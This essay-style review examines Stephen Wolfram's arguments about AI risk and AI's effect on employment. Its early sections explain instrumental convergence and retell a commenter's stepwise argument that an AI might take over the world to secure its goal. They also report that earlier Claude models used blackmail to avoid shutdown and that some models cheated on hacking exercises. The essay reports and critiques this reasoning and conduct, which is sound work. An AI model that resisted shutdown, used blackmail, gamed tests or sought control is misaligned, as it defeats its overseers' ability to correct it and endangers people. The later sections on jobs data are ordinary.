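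Wolfram had argued similarly in the essay that AIs, like nature, would just be following their rules, and that any intentions we saw in them would be our own way of describing what they do. But a chess program also just follows its rules, and it will beat nearly anyone whether or not it "wants" to win. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), Wolfram remarked during the conversation that he has long been used to computers smarter than he is. For most of that time, though, computers did a calculation when asked and then stopped.

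Chess also shows why irreducibility offers little reassurance. An amateur playing a strong program can't predict its moves, but can be very confident that it will win. In Wolfram's terms, the result is a pocket of reducibility in an otherwise unpredictable game. When he studied competing programs, he found that systematic winners typically exploit such a pocket. One LessWrong commenter tentatively suggested that Yudkowsky's argument didn't depend on whether AIs are irreducible, and complained that Wolfram kept returning to the subject.

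### Are most goals dangerous?

Later in the conversation, Wolfram considered a possibility much closer to Yudkowsky's concern, that small accidents in training might give an AI at least one goal that nobody intended. His intuition was that such a goal, picked more or less at random, usually wouldn't be lethal. He compared the range of possible goals to the range of possible mollusc shells, each of which ends up with some place in the environment.

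The argument for the opposite view is instrumental convergence, an idea that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it keeps running, has more resources and meets no interference. Systems with very different final goals therefore have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI whose goal has nothing to do with people could still endanger them, because they might switch it off and they use land and energy that it could use.

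Commenters on the LessWrong post discussed one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI whose only task is to copy a strawberry cell by cell. One of them reasoned that this would take decades of technical progress, which a nuclear war could interrupt, so the AI could improve its chances by taking over the world. The post's author objected that disabling the nuclear weapons would be easier. The commenter replied that people would repair the weapons or build new ones from stockpiled uranium, and could mine more if the stockpiles were gone. To reliably prevent nuclear war, the AI would need enough force to stop every government or enough influence to persuade them all to disarm for good, and either would be enough to take over the world.

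Each step is reasonable if the AI will do anything, however much it harms others, for a slightly better chance of success. The argument doesn't show that a real AI would be like that. An AI that stopped once its chances were good enough, or that cared what people would permit, would not go through these steps. The post was written by someone who already believed that powerful AI will kill everyone, but who still couldn't see why almost every goal would make an AI "go hard enough".

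The mollusc example is a weak answer to Yudkowsky's argument, however. Molluscs live side by side partly because none of them can take over the sea, and his argument is about systems much more capable than everything around them.

Instrumental convergence is also a problem for Wolfram's short-term remedy. He wants an AI constitution to free AIs from the competitiveness they may have inherited from us, but an AI without that competitiveness would still have a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Either inherited competitiveness or instrumental convergence could explain why earlier Claude models used blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sees a danger of extinction within ten years from machines with "preservation goals"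 of their own.

### How the conversation ended

Wolfram's view shifted a little by the end. One LessWrong commenter reports that in his closing remarks he said he "could be convinced" and now understood Yudkowsky's point better, but couldn't process it all on the spot. He urged Yudkowsky to firm up his rough calculations, since their intuitions differed. The post's author found this exasperating, because Yudkowsky had just spent three hours trying to firm up the intuitions.

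The request was fair but hard to meet. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), acknowledged that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Insiders who give a figure also define "doom" differently, as some mean extinction while others include lesser catastrophes.

Several commenters thought Wolfram hadn't done the reading. One agreed with a complaint Yudkowsky made towards the end, roughly that he was saying the forest was on fire while Wolfram wanted to define fire first. The commenter also faulted Yudkowsky for spending too long on contrived examples. The post's author was "incredibly frustrated" by the first hour but later enjoyed the conversation, and thought Wolfram had found a real problem when he asked how accidental quirks in training could cause unwanted behaviour later. The author preferred him in this respect to Richard Ngo, an AI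 researcher who had debated Yudkowsky a few years earlier and knew the arguments far better than Wolfram did.

These were reactions to what Wolfram said in 2024, and they don't address the essay's argument against an apex intelligence. Commenters on the essay itself raised other matters, such as whether neural networks resemble brains.

One commenter on the conversation gave a 20% chance that Wolfram would publicly oppose ambitious AI research within 18 months, and a 6% chance that he would become more optimistic. The 18 months ended around May 2026. In *Games between Programs*, published a few weeks later, Wolfram mentions competition among AIs only in passing and takes no position on extinction.

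## Will there be work left for people?

Wolfram expects that people will still have things to do, even though AIs that never harm anyone might in principle leave them with nothing. He gives one argument from the history of automation and another from irreducibility.

Wolfram argues that, historically, a new technology creates an occupation, many people take it up, and a later technology automates it while making other occupations possible. A century ago the spread of telephones created work for switchboard operators. Automatic switching ended that work but let telephone networks grow until, Wolfram says, they supported vastly more jobs than switchboards ever had. When computers took over the sums that accounting clerks had done by hand, companies attempted more complex transactions and governments wrote more complex regulations, and both created work for people. Wolfram grants that the new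 jobs often come after a delay and need different skills.

Wolfram argues from irreducibility that the cycle can't end, even if people decide they have enough and let everything run automatically. Because society is irreducible, something will always happen that the existing automation doesn't cover. For example, connecting the world's computers created the unplanned job of keeping them secure. Anyone who wants to preserve anything, even just the human species, will sooner or later have to respond to such surprises. There will be endlessly many possible responses, and no calculation can show which is right. Wolfram thinks people will have to choose, because goals come from human biological and cultural history. An AI that only runs on a computer, without a body or the prospect of death, has to get its goals from outside.

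### Census records and time diaries

In the essay's afterword, Wolfram compares the first argument with US Census records of occupations since 1850. Agriculture has fallen from just over half of American jobs to a few per cent. Construction has kept roughly the same share, presumably because builders used better tools to put up more complex buildings. Clerks and bank tellers have declined, while health care, engineering and education have grown. Jobs have spread across more categories, and dramatic changes have nearly always taken decades.

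Other research supports this. *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, in the newsletter forklightning, gives a similar data series, in which farming falls from over 40% of jobs in 1880 to under 2% today. A study led by the economist David Autor found that most American workers are in occupations that have emerged since 1940, according to MIT News' *Most work is new work, long-term study of U.S. census data shows*.

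These records are good evidence that automation hasn't used up the supply of work so far. But they count the people in each occupation and don't follow anyone from one job to the next, so they don't show what happened to the clerks. They also cover only one country and older machines. A tractor could replace a farmhand, but it couldn't do the office job that the farmhand's daughter took. *Technology and Labor Markets*, which covers almost two centuries, found that technology in the 20th century consistently raised demand for better-paid occupations and those that require more education. AI can now do much of the work in those occupations.

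Wolfram also uses diaries in which Americans recorded how they spent their days. Among people with paid work, average working hours have hardly changed in half a century, although computers went from being rare to outnumbering people. However, this average leaves out everyone without paid work, so it wouldn't change if AI put half of all workers out of a job and the rest kept working the same hours.

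### From more to do to paid work

Irreducibility implies at most that there will always be more to do. Whether anyone pays a person to do it depends on what else could do it, and at what price. An automatic telephone exchange could only switch calls, so the new tasks it created went to people. City Journal's *Something Like Fire* points out that an AI that learns new tasks could also take the new tasks it creates. Wolfram's example of a new job, computer security, is already partly open to AI, since the models that Kouremetis caught cheating were doing hacking exercises.

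Comparative advantage gives economists a better reason to expect that some jobs will remain. Suppose an hour of computing can produce 100 contracts or 10 garden designs, while a person can produce one of either in an hour. The AI is faster at both, but if computing is scarce, each garden it designs means ten fewer contracts, so it makes sense to leave the gardens to people. However, everyone could have a job and still earn too little to live on. If an hour of computing costs a dollar, a garden design costs ten cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that for an hour's work unless they particularly want a human designer.

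In a livestream in March 2026, Wolfram (2026) guessed that the Jacquard loom had put ordinary weavers out of business but left the people who designed fabrics "just fine", and added that he ought to research the history. In England, the power loom drove handloom weavers into poverty that lasted for decades. The economist David Ricardo had earlier viewed machinery more favorably, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* conceding that it could "render the population redundant", as Knowable Magazine recounts. DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, agrees with Wolfram that people have always found something else to do, but adds that societies have struggled to make sure the new work is secure and pays decently.

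New work has often paid well because it required expertise that few people had. Autor and Salomons think this helps explain why workers have kept their share of national income. New expertise would stop raising pay if AIs acquired it as quickly as people did.

### How many people does it take to choose?

Wolfram said in the livestream that automation creates more possibilities, and so more choices for people to make. He expects these choices to make up a growing part of the economy. He gave the example of podcasts, and doubted that anyone finds it plausible for AIs to generate them all. A person has to decide what other people will care about, he said, and that choice has no right answer.

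A growing share of the economy need not mean many jobs, though. A few podcasters can serve an audience of millions, and one person can set goals for a thousand AI agents. Even with AI, people would still choose the questions at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, but Jason Furman, who used to chair it, estimated that about ten people using AI could handle much of its analytical work, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

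Choosing may not have to stay with people either. Wolfram says that defining goals is something only humans can do "almost by definition", because he means goals that humans would recognise as their own. But an AI trained on human writing has absorbed a good deal of human history, and it may predict what people want better than a manager can. Wolfram would reply that predicting people's choices isn't the same as taking part in their history. That is a good reason for people to keep the final say, but it doesn't mean that having the final say must be a paid job.

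For now, AIs seem weak at judging what matters. Epoch AI, a research group, found in November 2026 that recent models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. This fits Wolfram's view, but his argument is about choices that nobody can grade as right or wrong. Experts can often agree on which findings are key, so developers can probably train models to get better at spotting them.

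People may also pay for human work because it is human. In another livestream, in May, Wolfram compared hand-woven carpets with machine-made ones and predicted that buyers would care more and more about where things came from. He also said this preference can fade. He had expected to want a human driver, but is now happy to let his self-driving car drive in almost all circumstances.

### Three forecasts

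The 2023 essay predicted that ChatGPT would create a need for prompt engineers, people skilled at writing instructions for AIs. By March 2026, Wolfram was saying that prompt engineering "was a thing" until AI partly automated it. The occupation fits his cycle but went through most of it in three years. Workers can hardly retrain for new jobs that disappear that fast.

Wolfram was also "quite sure" that general-purpose robots would come, "perhaps quite suddenly", and automate most jobs that consist of handling things. He expected cheap robot labour to create new work, for instance because people might routinely have houses built and taken down again. He gave no date, and in the March 2026 livestream he still said that successful humanoid robots would come eventually, but that he didn't know how quickly or how suddenly. Most of the construction, warehouse and kitchen jobs he had in mind still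 need people.

His third forecast was that AI would make traditional programming largely obsolete. This has come true for typing code, since AI now writes most of it at the leading AI companies, but programmers themselves haven't become obsolete. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) notes that software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to $148,000. These figures predate the much better coding agents of 2026, however. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that US software job listings have risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment among young developers has fallen by 20%.

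Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, explain this by dividing the job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that works for its users. AI mainly speeds up the building. Wolfram similarly expects the "mid-range" of many professions to disappear, including programmers who turn other people's specifications into code, but he expects plenty of work for those who decide what software should do, whom he calls "computationalists". He also thinks they will need a compact notation to check what an AI has built, since nobody can read thousands of lines of code. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because his company sells such a notation.

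### Hiring since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth.

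Young workers did much worse. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed group was therefore 19% smaller than if it had kept pace (89% of its original size instead of 110%), compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. Employers were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more, and the drop in hiring was mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them instead of to help them with the work.

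The researchers also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using companies with records since 2018. The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, with and without adjusting for how many people in each occupation had been to college.

| Age | Difference in growth | After allowing for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
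| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Controlling for education halves the gap for the youngest group, and the remaining gap could be zero, since its margin of error is about ten points either way. Education may be a rival explanation, or it may be how AI has its effect, since language models are good at what colleges teach. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and the overall divergence is larger in this sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe the pattern without claiming to prove that AI caused it.

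In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in summer 2026 using a national household survey, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a graduate who can't get a software job and works in a shop instead adds to the payroll gap without being unemployed.

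Counting layoffs also misses people whom nobody hired. New York asks companies to declare whether AI contributed to mass layoffs, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that only one had said so by late May 2026, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, in which about 3% (roughly 38 people) said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 6% (roughly 75) said they had got one that didn't exist before AI. These answers give some support to Wolfram's cycle, but people can't report losing a job that no one advertised. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be affecting the whole US labour market through slower hiring.

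Call centres come closest to repeating what happened to switchboard operators. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, although the industry has reportedly grown in the Philippines. The decline alone doesn't show that chatbots caused it.

All these effects may be small partly because many people don't use AI at work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which close to half of US workers had adopted AI.

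### Jobs, pastimes and education

Wolfram thinks a life can be worthwhile without a job. People do many things for company, amusement or satisfaction, and what seems worth doing changes over time. A person from a few centuries ago would struggle to understand why anyone walks on a treadmill. When a pastime becomes too easy, people move on to something harder.

In the March livestream, Wolfram cited anthropologists' accounts of societies with plenty of food, whose members supposedly spent their time on rituals. He suspects that preparing the harvest festival felt like hard work to them. But he also said that things tend to end "rather poorly" for people whose lives are easy and who haven't worked out what they want to do. In the time diaries, American men without paid work recently averaged nearly six hours a day on television, games and computers. Many of them were presumably ill, retired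 or looking for work, so this is weak evidence of how people would live if they had enough money and didn't need a job.

His advice on education follows from his view of work. He thinks students should learn broadly, practise working out which questions are worth asking, and leave the details to machines. He recommends learning to think computationally, but not learning a traditional programming language.

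The payroll study gives some reason to doubt the part about details. Young people lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge from practice. Workers have always gotten much of that practice from the routine parts of junior jobs, which employers now hand to AI. Someone who has never done that work may struggle to tell which questions are worth asking.
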